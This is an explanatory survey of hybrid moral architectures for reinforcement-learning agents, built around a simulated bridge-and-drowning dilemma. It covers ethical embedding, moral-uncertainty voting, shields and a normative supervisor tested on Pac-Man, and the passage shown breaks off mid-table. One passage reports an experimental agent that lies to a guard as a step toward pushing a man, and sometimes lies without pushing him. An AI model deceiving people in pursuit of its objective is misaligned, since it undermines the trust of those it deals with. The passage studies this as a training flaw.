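# Combining moral rules and learned behaviour in artificial agents, tested in a simulated bridge dilemma

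## The bridge scenario and the ideas it rests on

The bridge world is a small computer simulation for studying how a machine could respect moral duties while it does an ordinary job. It has a grid with a northern and a southern shore, water in between, and a narrow bridge. A delivery robot starts in the north with a package and has to bring it to a spot in the south as fast as it can. People also wander across the grid. Sometimes someone falls off the bridge by accident, and if the robot steps onto a bridge square where a person is standing, that person falls in too. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the robot pulls them out.

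In most situations it is easy to say what the robot ought to do. It should put off its delivery to help a drowning person if the way is clear, and let someone on the bridge cross first if nobody is in the water. The choice is hard when one person is drowning on the far side and another is on the bridge, blocking the robot's path. If the robot waits, the first person may drown, but if it hurries across, it knocks the second into the water.

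A machine that maximises only a reward for deliveries will neither wait nor rescue anyone. If someone is on the bridge, it moves on, the person falls, and the package arrives on time. Its designers could add penalties for pushing people and bonuses for saving them, but they would have to choose the size of each. Those sizes would determine what the machine does in the hard case, even if nobody had thought about that case.

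Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, proposed the bridge world as the running example for a new kind of robot control. The five researchers, all at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Saarbrücken, wanted to combine explicit moral rules with behaviour that a machine learns by trial and error, which is called a hybrid architecture. They reported no experiments and left the evaluation for later. For her master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) then programmed the simulation, built the robot's software and tested it. The thesis's two reviewers, Verena Wolf and Kevin Baum, were her co-authors on the 2024 paper, so the results are a first test of the idea by the people who proposed it.

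### The trolley and the footbridge

Philosophers had been arguing about similar cases for decades. Foot (1967) compared two of them in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. In one, a runaway tram is heading for five workers, and the driver can only switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the other, rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge produces the culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who committed it, but could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Either act would kill one person and save five, yet most people would tell the driver to switch tracks and would be appalled if the judge had the innocent man executed.

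Foot explained the difference by separating negative duties to refrain from injuring people from positive duties to aid them. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so his negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure a man to help others. Foot held that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them, and she pointed out that even a parent with starving children may not commit murder to feed them.

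Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the trolley problem its name and its most famous variant. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, traces that variant to Thomson's *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976). In the version Thomson (1985) retells in her own *The Trolley Problem*, someone on a footbridge sees a trolley heading for five workmen and could stop it by shoving a very heavy man over the railing into its path. Everybody she asked thought that this would be wrong. But she also described a passer-by who finds a switch beside the track and can turn the trolley away from the five and onto one. A rule that killing one is worse than letting five die would forbid him to throw the switch, because he would be killing the one, whereas if he did nothing he would only be letting the five die, but Thomson thought he may throw it.

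Thomson explained the difference between the two cases by the means used. The passer-by takes a threat that already exists and points it at fewer people, and turning a trolley does not in itself wrong anyone. Toppling a man off a footbridge, however, infringes a right of his even if he lands unhurt. Lillehammer reports that Thomson later denied that the passer-by may throw the switch.

Like these cases, the bridge world sets a duty not to harm against a duty to help, but the person on the bridge is only in the way, and pushing them is not what saves anyone. In Foot's terms, the bridge rule (if a person is on the bridge, do not push them off, or in the 2024 version, wait) is a negative duty, and the rescue rule (if a person is drowning, rescue them) is a positive one. A follower of Foot would be inclined to put the bridge rule first, whereas Baum and colleagues put rescue first in their worked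 example. Their order is more defensible in the simulation because a push need not kill, as the robot may still have time to pull out the person it knocked in. Dargasz adds more generally that intuitions about the hard case shift with the likelihood of a push, the harm it would do, and the chance of reaching the drowning person in time without one.

### Machines that take morality into account

Trolley scenarios appeared early on in the discussion of robots, and *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) opened with one. Machine ethics is the study of what it would take for machines to act morally and whether people should build such machines at all. Its central notion is the artificial moral agent, which *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) defines as an AI system that can recognise the morally relevant aspects of a situation and take them into account in its decisions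 and actions.

That leaves open how much of human morality the machine must share. Misselhorn relies on a scale by the philosopher James Moor. The lowest level consists of devices that merely have good or bad effects, such as a digital watch that helps its owner to be on time. The next consists of devices with a value built into their construction, such as a cash machine that always pays out the right amount or an aircraft alarm that sounds when the ground is too near. An explicit ethical agent goes further, because it represents morally relevant information and works out a decision from it, much as a chess program represents the board and works out a move. Full ethical agents also have consciousness and free will, which so far only human beings have. Moor recommended explicit agents as the sensible goal for engineers, and the robot in the bridge world belongs at this level.

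Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen aimed at a similar level, which they called functional morality, in their book *Moral Machines*. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a machine can have functional morality without being conscious. Such a machine monitors the harm it might do and the duties it might neglect, and adjusts its behaviour. Misselhorn adds that a functional moral agent bears no moral responsibility for what it does, so on her view the robot on the bridge could not be morally responsible for a push into the water.

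### Rules from above, habits from below

The field still divides approaches to building such an agent into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, the three listed in the subtitle of *Artificial morality* (2005), by Allen, Smit and Wallach.

In a top-down design, programmers write moral principles into the software, which derives from them what to do in a particular case. In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen recalled that he came to the subject this way, by asking whether ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. The standard complaint is that abstract principles are hard to apply to particular situations. A machine that follows the utilitarian principle, for instance, has to add up the consequences of each action, and there is no natural point at which to stop. Principles can also conflict. "Do not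 injure people" and "help people in danger" are both sound and both apply in the hard case on the bridge, but neither includes a rule for which takes priority.

Misselhorn discusses a deeper worry, the frame problem. Any new piece of information might matter to a decision, and nobody knows how to write general rules that sort the relevant from the irrelevant. She does not consider this fatal, since principles can still cover part of morality. The bridge world avoids the problem altogether because its simulator supplies labels, which are morally relevant facts that it reports as true of the current state, such as "a person is drowning". The relevant facts are therefore already picked out before the robot acts, which makes the simulation an easier test for rules than any real street or hospital would be.

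Bottom-up designs start without principles, and the machine learns moral behaviour from data or experience through a process that imitates evolution or the upbringing of a child. Misselhorn connects this to moral particularism, the view that moral skill lies in seeing what matters in each situation and depends little on general principles. She objects on practical grounds that it is hard to tell when such a machine has learned enough to count as competent, to predict what it will do next, and to reconstruct afterwards why it did what it did. She would keep bottom-up machines inside closely controlled laboratories.

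A hybrid design is meant to combine the reliability of rules with the flexibility of learning. In Misselhorn's description, designers fix a framework of values in advance, and the machine learns to adapt it to particular contexts. The bridge robot divides these roles somewhat differently. Explicit rules determine its current duty, and learned behaviour lets it carry out that duty, for example by finding the way to a person in the water. In 2022, before anyone had proposed the bridge world, Misselhorn called hybrids promising but still at an early stage.

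### Learning to deliver a package

The learned half of the robot comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that produce the highest total over time. This is easiest to see with no people on the grid and only the delivery to make, which is the version Dargasz uses to introduce the formal model.

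In the model, a state describes the situation, which here is just the robot's position. An action is a single move (left, right, up or down). After each move the robot is in a new state and receives a reward, which in this task is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A policy is the strategy the robot learns, and it assigns an action to each state, here each square on the grid. The robot has to find the bridge by exploring, and early in training most of its moves bring no reward.

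Training aims at the policy with the highest expected discounted return. The discounted return from time step $t$ onward is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t-1}\, r_k ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward that arrives at step $k$, $T$ is the last step of the run, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The word "expected" is there because chance may affect what happens along the way, in which case the policy has to do well on average.

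Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Dargasz gives as an example, and the shortest route takes ten moves. The only reward comes with the tenth move, so the return at the start is $0.99^9 \approx 0.914$. If the robot steps back once and then forward again to let somebody off the bridge, it needs twelve moves and the return drops to $0.99^{11} \approx 0.895$. A rescue that adds twenty moves reduces it to $0.99^{29} \approx 0.747$. With $\gamma = 1$, every successful delivery would be worth exactly 1, however slow, so in this model a faster delivery earns a higher return only because of the discount factor.

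These small numbers explain the behaviour of the pure delivery machine. When the people return to the grid, a robot whose state contains only its own position cannot react to them, because its policy gives the same move for a bridge square whether or not somebody is standing there. If the designers add everyone's position to the state but leave the reward unchanged, the robot can learn to tell an empty bridge from an occupied one. However, waiting still reduces its reward by about 0.018 and pushing does not reduce it at all, so the best policy under that reward is to keep moving.

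### Reasons and duties

Baum and colleagues wanted normative reasons to guide the robot where its reward is not enough. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting in a certain way. For example, the fact that someone is drowning is a reason to rescue them, and the fact that someone is standing on the bridge is a reason not to barge across.

In everyday talk, "reason" often means something psychological. Misselhorn, in a tradition going back to David Hume, uses the word for a pair of mental states that explain an action. For example, I went to the library because I wanted a novel and believed the library had it. People have long disputed whether a robot can have beliefs and desires. Normative reasons avoid much of this dispute because they are facts about the situation. The drowning person gives the robot a reason to help even if the robot doesn't stop.

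Philosophers also disagree about what makes a fact a reason, and Dargasz lists several of their answers. Some hold that reasons are the facts it is appropriate to consider in deliberation, others that they are the facts that determine whether an action is required, permitted or forbidden, and others that they get their force from good or valuable ends. Still others think the notion is basic and the question has no informative answer. The robot's designers don't have to choose between these views, because they need only a list of facts and the actions those facts favour.

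A reason is weaker than an overriding duty, because other reasons may count against the same action. The overriding duty is what remains once all the reasons have been weighed. When the bridge is occupied and nobody is drowning, the robot has a reason not to push and no reason against it, so its duty is not to push. When someone is drowning as well, the robot also has a reason to rescue them. Often it can still satisfy both reasons, for example because the person on the bridge is not in its way. Baum and colleagues speak of a conflict only when no single next action complies with both rules. A ranking then decides which reason takes priority.

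A reason still counts when another outweighs it. If the robot ranks rescue higher and pushes its way across, the person's presence on the bridge is still a reason against what it did. If the robot had instead deleted the bridge rule, it would also push people when no one needed rescuing. Thomson similarly suggested that her passer-by wronged the one man even if he was permitted to turn the trolley, which would explain why some people who approve of the act remain uncomfortable with it.

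Dargasz's case for reasons starts from the fact that ethicists have not agreed on a correct theory and are unlikely to do so before autonomous robots are in wide use. She argues that a machine which learns morality from rewards is tied to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results alone, and that a machine which obeys fixed rules is tied to deontology, which judges actions by whether they conform to rules or principles. People manage without settling that dispute, by noticing reasons and putting one ahead of another. This is a fair description of how people often decide, but it does not make the robot neutral. Somebody still has to approve the ranking, and "rescue comes before not pushing" is a substantial moral claim that Foot, for one, would have wanted to argue about.

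Baum and colleagues leave open which action is right in the hard case and require only that the robot's action be justifiable. They distinguish two kinds of justification. An action is internally justified if the agent's reasons, taken together, favour it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually exist favour it. If a robot has never acquired the rescue rule and carries its package past a drowning person, its action is internally justified because it fits every reason the robot has, even though the person drowns. Internal justification is therefore only as good as the robot's set of reasons. But it helps locate the mistake, because someone who inspects the robot can find that the rescue rule is missing and add it. This is much harder when the robot has only a policy trained on points.

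## Putting moral value in the reward

Designers who build morality into a robot's reward have to choose the sizes of the penalties and bonuses. The best-developed version of this approach replaces part of that choice by calculating how heavily moral reward must count for the robot to put morality ahead of its delivery in every situation it can reach. Dargasz trained an agent this way as a rival to her hybrid. On the first test map, the reward-based agent pushed nobody off the bridge and rescued everyone who fell in.

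### Reward vectors

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the single reward after each move becomes a reward vector, which is a list with one number for each goal. The bridge needs two entries,

$$\vec{R} = (R_{\text{instr}},\; R_{\text{moral}}).$$

The first reward is the familiar one for delivery. In the simplest version that Dargasz describes, the second reward is −1 when the robot pushes someone into the water, +1 when it has rescued everyone, and 0 otherwise. Every policy then has two expected returns, and a policy that does well on one may do badly on the other.

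*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the method's uses in AI alignment, repeats an argument that a reward with separate entries may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to get from a single-number reward. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests giving each virtue its own entry, so that designers could pick a policy that reaches a minimum score on every virtue.

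The robot can follow only one policy at a time, however, so somebody has to choose the trade-off. The program can compute all the policies that would be best under some way of combining the entries and let people choose among them. More often, the designers combine the entries in advance, usually as a weighted sum, and train the robot on the total with any standard learning method. The weights then determine how much delivery the robot gives up for a given gain in morality.

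### The smallest sufficient weight

Designers had long used rewards to encourage ethical behaviour, but they had no theoretical guarantee that an agent would learn it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2021) aimed to provide one in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* with a method called ethical embedding, which changes the environment's rewards but not the learning program. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, describes this as a shift from modifying agents to designing their environments.

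The method starts from three reward functions. $R_0$ covers the agent's own job, $R_N$ contains penalties for breaking moral requirements, and $R_E$ contains rewards for praiseworthy actions. In Dargasz's version these stand for delivering, pushing and rescuing. A policy is ethically optimal if no other policy has a higher expected discounted return from $R_N + R_E$. The embedding then replaces the three functions with one,

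$$R' = R_0 + w_e\,(R_N + R_E),$$

where $w_e$ is the ethical weight. An algorithm looks for the smallest positive $w_e$ at which every policy that is optimal under $R'$ is also ethically optimal. Any standard learning program that trains on $R'$ will then behave in an ethically optimal way, provided that it gets close enough to an optimal policy. The method takes the smallest such weight so as to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning.

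A made-up case shows where such a weight comes from. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, which is the value Dargasz used in training. The robot is one step from its delivery, which would end the run and earn a return of 1. Somebody is drowning elsewhere on the map. The robot needs 10 moves to rescue them, and if it then goes back, it delivers the package on move 20. With a moral reward of 1 for the rescue, turning back pays more only if

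$$w_e \times 0.9^{9} + 0.9^{19} > 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_e > \frac{1 - 0.135}{0.387} \approx 2.23 .$$

With a weight of 2, the rescue earns about 0.91 in total, and the best policy is to deliver the package and let the person drown. With a weight of 2.5, it earns about 1.10, and the best policy is to turn back and rescue the person. At the threshold the two policies tie, so both are optimal even though one abandons the person. This is why the condition covers every optimal policy.

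The algorithm does this for all policies at once. It plots each policy's delivery return on one axis and its moral return on the other. Here, delivering immediately is the point (1, 0), and rescuing first is roughly (0.135, 0.387). For any weight, at least one best policy lies at a corner of the convex hull, the outer boundary of these points, and the algorithm works along that boundary.

The weight the robot needs depends on where it is. Suppose it is 10 moves from its goal, can reach the drowning person on move 8, and would then deliver on move 14. The same arithmetic gives a threshold of only about 0.28, because the robot cannot deliver immediately. Dargasz found a similar gap on her first map. When every run began from the same fixed start, the algorithm returned a weight of 0.53. When she took all states into account, it returned 3.56, because in one state the robot is about to deliver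 and has to turn back for people in the water. She then trained the reward-based agent with 3.45, slightly below that minimum, and gives no reason for the difference. The guarantee over all states therefore did not cover the agent she tested, although the shortfall could matter only in states that need a weight between 3.45 and 3.56.

Ethical optimality is also a demanding standard. If delivering the package did not end the run, a robot one step from its goal could deliver first and reach the drowning person on move 12 instead of move 10. If the person can hold out that long, the detour leaves them in the water for two more moves. But it lowers the discounted moral return from 0.387 to 0.314, so the embedding has to rule it out, which takes a weight of about 11.75. Dargasz remarks that this strict priority of morality over the job, which her own hybrid also assumes, is open to debate.

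The ethical weight does not settle the hard case on the bridge, because it multiplies the penalty for pushing and the reward for rescuing by the same number. Suppose the person in the water will drown if the robot waits, but the robot can get everyone out of the water by move 8 if it pushes its way across on the first move. With the simple rewards above, pushing has a moral return of $-1 + 0.9^7 \approx -0.52$ and waiting has a return of 0, so the ethically optimal robot lets the person drown at any ethical weight. If the designers had set the rescue reward at 3, pushing would have a moral return of about +0.43 and the ethically optimal robot would push. The decision changes at a rescue reward of roughly 2.1, a threshold the designers are unlikely to have had in mind. Dargasz objects that this approach settles conflicts between duties implicitly, through the numbers, and gives nobody direct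 control over the result.

### What the guarantee depends on

To do this calculation, the designers must know every state the agent could be in. Even a small bridge map has too many states to list by hand. Dargasz adapted code that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had written for one game so that it would work on any bridge map. Her program collected states by repeatedly placing the robot and the people at random and then making random moves. The guarantee therefore holds only as far as this sample matches the real set of states.

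According to Dargasz, the algorithm also needs a deterministic world, in which each action in a given state has exactly one result. A bridge on which a collision knocks the person off only half the time is not deterministic. Designers could estimate the probabilities, but Dargasz argues that this would add to an already heavy computation and give up the formal guarantee. Ethical optimality is still well defined when outcomes involve chance, because its definition uses expected returns, but it is harder to calculate.

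The weights she obtained also varied from map to map:

| Map | Ethical weight |
|---|---|
| First test map, fixed start | 0.53 |
| First test map, all states | 3.56 |
| Two bridges, person falls in at the lower shore | 1.95 |
| Two bridges, person falls in at the right bridge | 2.2 |
| Two bridges, left one blocked by a person | 1.95 |
| Two bridges, right one blocked by a person | 2.49 |
| Larger map, three bridges and four people | no result within two hours |

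The larger map was only 9 squares by 9, compared with 7 by 7 for the others, so computing time is a serious obstacle.

Dargasz counts the need to recompute the weight for each map as a further drawback. This is less of a problem than it seems, because any weight above the minimum gives the same guarantee. Raising the weight only increases the lead of the morally best policies. A weight of 4 would have been enough for every map that has a figure in the table. The designer of a new map would still have to run the calculation to be sure that 4 was enough, and a needlessly large moral reward may make the delivery harder to learn. But most of the work of moving to a new map is retraining the policy, which is necessary whether or not the weight changes.

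Later work has extended the method without removing the limit on problem size. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023) developed an embedding for several agents that learn side by side, which guarantees that they all put the ethical objective before their individual ones. Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that this version works only for small problems and propose a deep learning extension.

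### When moral theories disagree

In ethical embedding, somebody has to set the moral rewards beforehand, such as −1 for a push and +1 for a rescue. A follower of Foot would choose different numbers from a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, asked how an agent could learn when its designers are unsure which moral theory is right. They gave each theory a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, with all the credences adding up to 1.

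The simplest method is to maximise expected choice-worthiness. Each theory $i$ assigns a score $W_i$ to every action and its immediate outcome, and the agent trains on the average of the scores weighted by the credences $C_i$:

$$R = \sum_i C_i W_i .$$

Ecoffet and Lehman tested this in a small grid version of the trolley problem. The trolley moves towards $X$ people, one square to the right at each step, where $X$ varies between 1 and 10. If the agent stands on a switch in time, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander. The utilitarian score is minus the number of people harmed. The deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes, so it is −1 for switching and 0 for doing nothing, however many people the trolley hits.

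With equal credences, switching is better whenever more than two people are on the main track. This threshold depends on scoring a deontological violation as −1. Deontology gives no reason to choose −1 over −10, since both represent the same preference for leaving the switch alone. With −10, switching is better only when $X$ is above 11, which never happens in this world, so a designer can reverse the verdict just by changing the units.

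Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for methods in which a theory's influence depends on its credence alone. In the first, Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory. Each network gets the same number of votes for the whole run and learns how to distribute them to get the best outcome by its own theory's scores. At every step the program scales the votes by credence and carries out the action with the highest total.

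Nash voting removes the problem of units but creates two others. With only one decision to make, both networks use their whole voting budget on it, so the theory with the higher credence wins whether two people are on the track or ten. The method also rules out compromise. In a second grid world, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The utilitarian scores for these options are −1, −2 and $-X$, and the deontological scores are −4, −1 and 0. If $X$ is large, diverting the trolley is a reasonable compromise, but neither theory ranks it first, and Nash voting never chose it, apart from minor artefacts.

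The second method, variance voting, allows no tactics. The program computes $Q_i(s,a)$, the total score that theory $i$ can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the joint policy. It turns these values into votes by putting them on a common scale, and the agent takes the action with the largest sum

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average over the available actions and $\sigma_i$ measures how widely its values typically spread across the states the agent meets. (The published formula also has a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.)

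Changing the deontological penalty from 1 to 10 now has no effect, because $\sigma_i$ grows by the same factor. The stakes still matter, because a crowded track produces a larger than usual difference in the utilitarian values. As a rough illustration, if the first grid world were reduced to a single choice with $X$ spread evenly between 1 and 10, an agent with equal credences would switch once more than about six people were on the main track. In the experiments, variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

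It also failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that no sensible agent would take, scored −300 by the utilitarian theory and −10 by the deontological one. The trained agent never took this action, but its availability widened the spread of the utilitarian values much more than that of the deontological ones. This weakened the utilitarian vote, and in many cases the agent stopped switching. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that any voting rule without chance or a dictator must sometimes either choose an option that every voter likes less than another or let an irrelevant option change the result. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore recommend no single method for all cases.

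Their most instructive failure comes from the learning method. In another grid world, a guard protects the large man, and the agent must lie to the guard before it can push the man. The lie doesn't affect the utilitarian score. Under deontology it is wrong, though far less so than pushing. If the agent lies and then leaves the man alone, it therefore breaks a rule and saves nobody. The agent did this in many cases when the theories' values came from ordinary Q-learning, a standard method.

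Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best possible action will follow it. For the utilitarian values, the best action after lying is to push the man, so lying received a high estimate and won the first vote. At the next step, the deontological vote against pushing was usually stronger, so the agent did not push him. Ecoffet and Lehman call this the illusion of control. They fix it by basing each theory's estimates on the action that the joint policy takes next. With that change, the agent lied without pushing only in rare cases, which they attribute to minor instabilities in training. The problem can arise in any design that learns separate values for separate goals and combines them at each step. Ethical embedding avoids it by adding up the rewards before learning begins.

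These experiments are illustrations more than measurements. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant once, and where training was unstable, they chose the most representative plot by eye. Designers must still choose the credences, either from their own beliefs or from a survey of the people concerned. A credence is at least easier to discuss in public than the size of a penalty.

### One reward and many reasons

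Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, question the assumption, made in much of this research, that moral good and evil are simply further goals for a user to specify. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" in all areas that have norms, including morality, law and self-interest. Their points also apply to the voting methods, though they do not discuss them.

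Knoks and Slavkovik first ask for a moral reward function that is distinct from the reward for the agent's job. One of their examples is a program by Noothigattu and colleagues that plays Pac-Man without eating ghosts. It infers rewards from demonstrations of the desired play and uses those rewards to learn a constrained policy. Another component switches between this policy and one that plays for points. Because the demonstrations combine competent play with sparing the ghosts, the inferred rewards do too. They argue that in such a system it isn't clear how to apply the word "moral" to an action. Ethical embedding meets their requirement at the design stage, where the designers write down $R_N + R_E$ separately from $R_0$, but the trained agent receives only the sum.

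Their second complaint is that a single moral signal allows for only one kind of moral reason. Promises and harms are different kinds of reasons, and adding them together makes them interchangeable. In the bridge calculation with a rescue reward of 3, the robot that pushes and rescues has a moral return of 0.43. This is the sum of 1.43 for saving people and −1 for a shove that somebody may deserve an apology for, but readers can't tell that from the total alone.

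Several moral signals would help, and Knoks and Slavkovik look more favourably on a 2026 version of the method by Rodriguez-Soto's group. It gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values, and the agent maximises the highest-ranked value first, then the next, and so on. They still object that the ranking never changes. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a dinner date, but on the usual philosophical view, a promise may outweigh someone's welfare in other situations. The same objection applies to a hybrid robot that always ranks rescue above not pushing. Knoks and Slavkovik also find it odd that the list of ethical values includes "achievement", which stands for the agent's own job. Wherever achievement ranks above another value, the agent will sometimes put its job before morality.

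### Does a reward commit the designer to consequentialism?

Dargasz's philosophical objection to rewards is that they tie the designer to consequentialism. The usual reply is to "consequentialize" the other theories, which means ranking consequences so that the actions a theory permits are always those with the best consequences. A ban on pushing, for example, becomes a ranking that gives a very low rank to any outcome in which the robot has pushed someone. If every theory could be rewritten this way, a reward could express all of them. Dargasz notes that philosophers strongly disagree about whether this is possible.

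For a world as small as the bridge, the reply largely succeeds. The deontological scores of Ecoffet and Lehman distinguish harm that the agent causes from harm that it allows. In ethical embedding, the penalty $R_N$ depends on the state and the action, so it can punish a kind of act regardless of its outcome. With −1 for a push and +1 for rescuing everyone, the robot in the hard case does not push and lets the person drown. A follower of Foot would be inclined to order the duties in the same way. A reward can therefore favour the actions that a non-consequentialist theory requires, and the objection is too strong if it concerns only behaviour.

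Some moral theories are hard to translate into rewards. Some philosophers believe in genuine dilemmas, in which every available action is wrong. A reward can't represent these if "optimal" means "right", because in a finite world at least one policy always has the highest return. Other theories forbid the robot to push one person now even if that would keep it from pushing two people later. With a flat penalty for each push, however, pushing the one person now gives the higher return, at least when discounting is slight. Designers could make the penalty for the first push larger than the penalties for all later pushes combined, but the robot would then have to keep a record of its past, and every later push would carry a comparatively small penalty.

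Translating a moral theory into consequentialist terms also loses its explanation of why an act is wrong. A Kantian might say that shoving someone off a bridge is wrong because it fails to respect them. In the consequentialized version, it is wrong because the outcome ranks low, and the number −1 is the same whether the designer had respect, rights or suffering in mind. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a reason such as "people are dying" explains why an action is right but leaves open why it counts as a reason, so Kantians and utilitarians can both accept it. This supports the claim of Baum and colleagues that reasons are better common ground for rival theories than a total score, at least for people who want to know why the robot acted as it did.

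Absolute prohibitions are the hardest rules to represent with a weighted sum. If a push carries a penalty of 100 and a rescue a reward of 1, then more than a hundred rescues outweigh a push, leaving discounting aside. The bridge world never has that many people in it, but chance has a similar effect, because the expected penalty for a 1 per cent risk of pushing someone only equals the reward for one rescue. Ecoffet and Lehman mention that a strict order of considerations, in which a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied, may represent such theories better. A reward vector can preserve that order, but a single sum in general cannot. A designer who wants to rule out pushing entirely can also leave the reward unchanged and remove pushing from the robot's available actions.

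## Filtering learned actions through fixed rules

Researchers call a filter that removes forbidden actions a shield. The term comes from safe reinforcement learning, which tries to keep learning agents away from harmful states. The agent learns its job from rewards as usual, and a separate layer of rules blocks forbidden actions. This is the simplest hybrid architecture. It suits absolute prohibitions because no reward, however large, can make a blocked action available.

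### Before or after the choice

Dargasz distinguishes shields by when they act. A pre-shield removes impermissible actions before the agent chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with a safe default action if it breaks a rule.

Suppose the robot is on the northern shore, directly above the bridge. A person is on the first bridge square, and nobody is in the water. The robot can move left, right, up or down, stand still, or try to pull somebody out of the water. Only moving down would push the person into the water. The robot was trained only on deliveries, and its goal is ten moves away. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learned values are about 0.914 for moving down, 0.904 for standing still and 0.895 for stepping away.

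A pre-shield deletes "down" from the list, and the robot takes the best remaining action, for example standing still. With a post-shield, the robot chooses "down" and the shield replaces it with a default action. The result is the same if the default is standing still, but if the designers picked "up", the robot walks away from the bridge and loses two moves instead of one. In a variant that Dargasz describes, the agent submits a ranked list and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe action. This gives the same result as a pre-shield if the ranking follows the same values.

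Both kinds can go wrong if the policy was trained without the shield. The 0.904 for standing still assumes that the robot can move down at the next step. If the person never leaves the bridge, as on some of Dargasz's test maps, that assumption is always false, and the robot may wait forever even though a second bridge is free a few squares away. Ecoffet and Lehman found the same illusion of control in their voting agents. A robot trained with the shield can learn to use the second bridge.

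### The normative supervisor

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues presented a shield that works out at every step what a set of written norms requires. They described it at greater length in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). The supervisor receives the current state and the list of possible moves, removes those that violate a norm, and passes the rest to an already trained policy. Dargasz classifies it as a post-shield, but by her own definition it is a pre-shield.

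The norms are written in defeasible deontic logic. A deontic logic is a logic of obligation. It has a symbol $O(p)$ for "$p$ is obligatory", from which prohibition and permission follow:

$$F(p) \equiv O(\neg p), \qquad P(p) \equiv \neg O(\neg p).$$

"Defeasible" means that new information can overturn a conclusion. Strict rules have no exceptions, defeasible rules hold unless something counts against them, and rules called defeaters only block conclusions. A superiority relation states which of two conflicting rules wins.

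Let $B$ mean that someone is standing on the bridge, and let $D$ mean that someone else is drowning whom the robot can reach in time only by pushing the first person. A defeasible rule from $B$ to $O(\neg \text{push})$ forbids the push. If the designers add a defeater that blocks this rule whenever $D$ holds, the robot may push but doesn't have to. If they instead add a rule from $D$ to $O(\text{push})$ and rank it above the first rule, the robot must push. The logic can therefore distinguish between saying that Thomson's passer-by may throw the switch and saying that he must.

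To derive an obligation, a theorem prover called SPINdle looks for an applicable rule that supports it. It then checks that every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger rule.

The set of norms, or norm base, contains regulative norms, which state what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and constitutive norms, which state what counts as what. Constitutive norms are needed because the program can only choose directions, so a norm about pushing or eating has to be linked to moves in particular directions. Neufeld and colleagues worked with the arcade game Pac-Man and the norm "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts". In their norm base, going north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is edible and within one square of where Pac-Man would land. They included the margin because the ghost moves too, and they chose to treat a risky move as a violation. The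 ban on eating ghosts then implies a ban on going north in that situation. The bridge would need a similar norm, under which moving down counts as pushing when someone is on the square below.

Sometimes every move violates a norm. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each possible move $a$, it adds $O(a)$ to the theory, runs the prover again and counts the rules:

$$\text{score}(a) = \#\text{applied} - \#\text{defeated}.$$

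The policy receives the highest-scoring moves and breaks any tie. The 2022 paper traces the inspiration to the seventh-century Indian philosopher Kumārila, who discussed the principle that when commands in the Vedas conflict, one should prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

Counting violations is a crude way to compare wrongs, because breaking a trivial norm counts as much as breaking a grave one. If pushing someone and abandoning someone counted equally, the agent on the bridge would follow its delivery policy and take whichever action got the package there sooner. Designers can avoid this by ranking the two norms, but then they have to settle the moral question themselves.

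### Vegan and vegetarian Pac-Man

In the version of Pac-Man that Neufeld and colleagues used, the player moves through a maze of 20 by 11 squares with 97 food pellets and two randomly moving ghosts, one blue and one orange. The player gains 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 point per time step. A player who touches a ghost normally loses the game and 500 points, but after eating one of the two power pellets, the player can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The maximum score is 2,170, or 1,370 for a player who eats no ghosts.

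They used two learned policies. The "safe" one came from training that didn't distinguish edible ghosts from dangerous ones, so it avoided both. The "hungry" one had learned to hunt edible ghosts. The "vegan" norm base forbade eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" one protected only the blue ghost. They played 100 games in each condition:

| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
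|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | none | 88% | 1,189.4 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Hungry | none | 87% | 1,503.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Safe | vegan | 89% | 1,193.4 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
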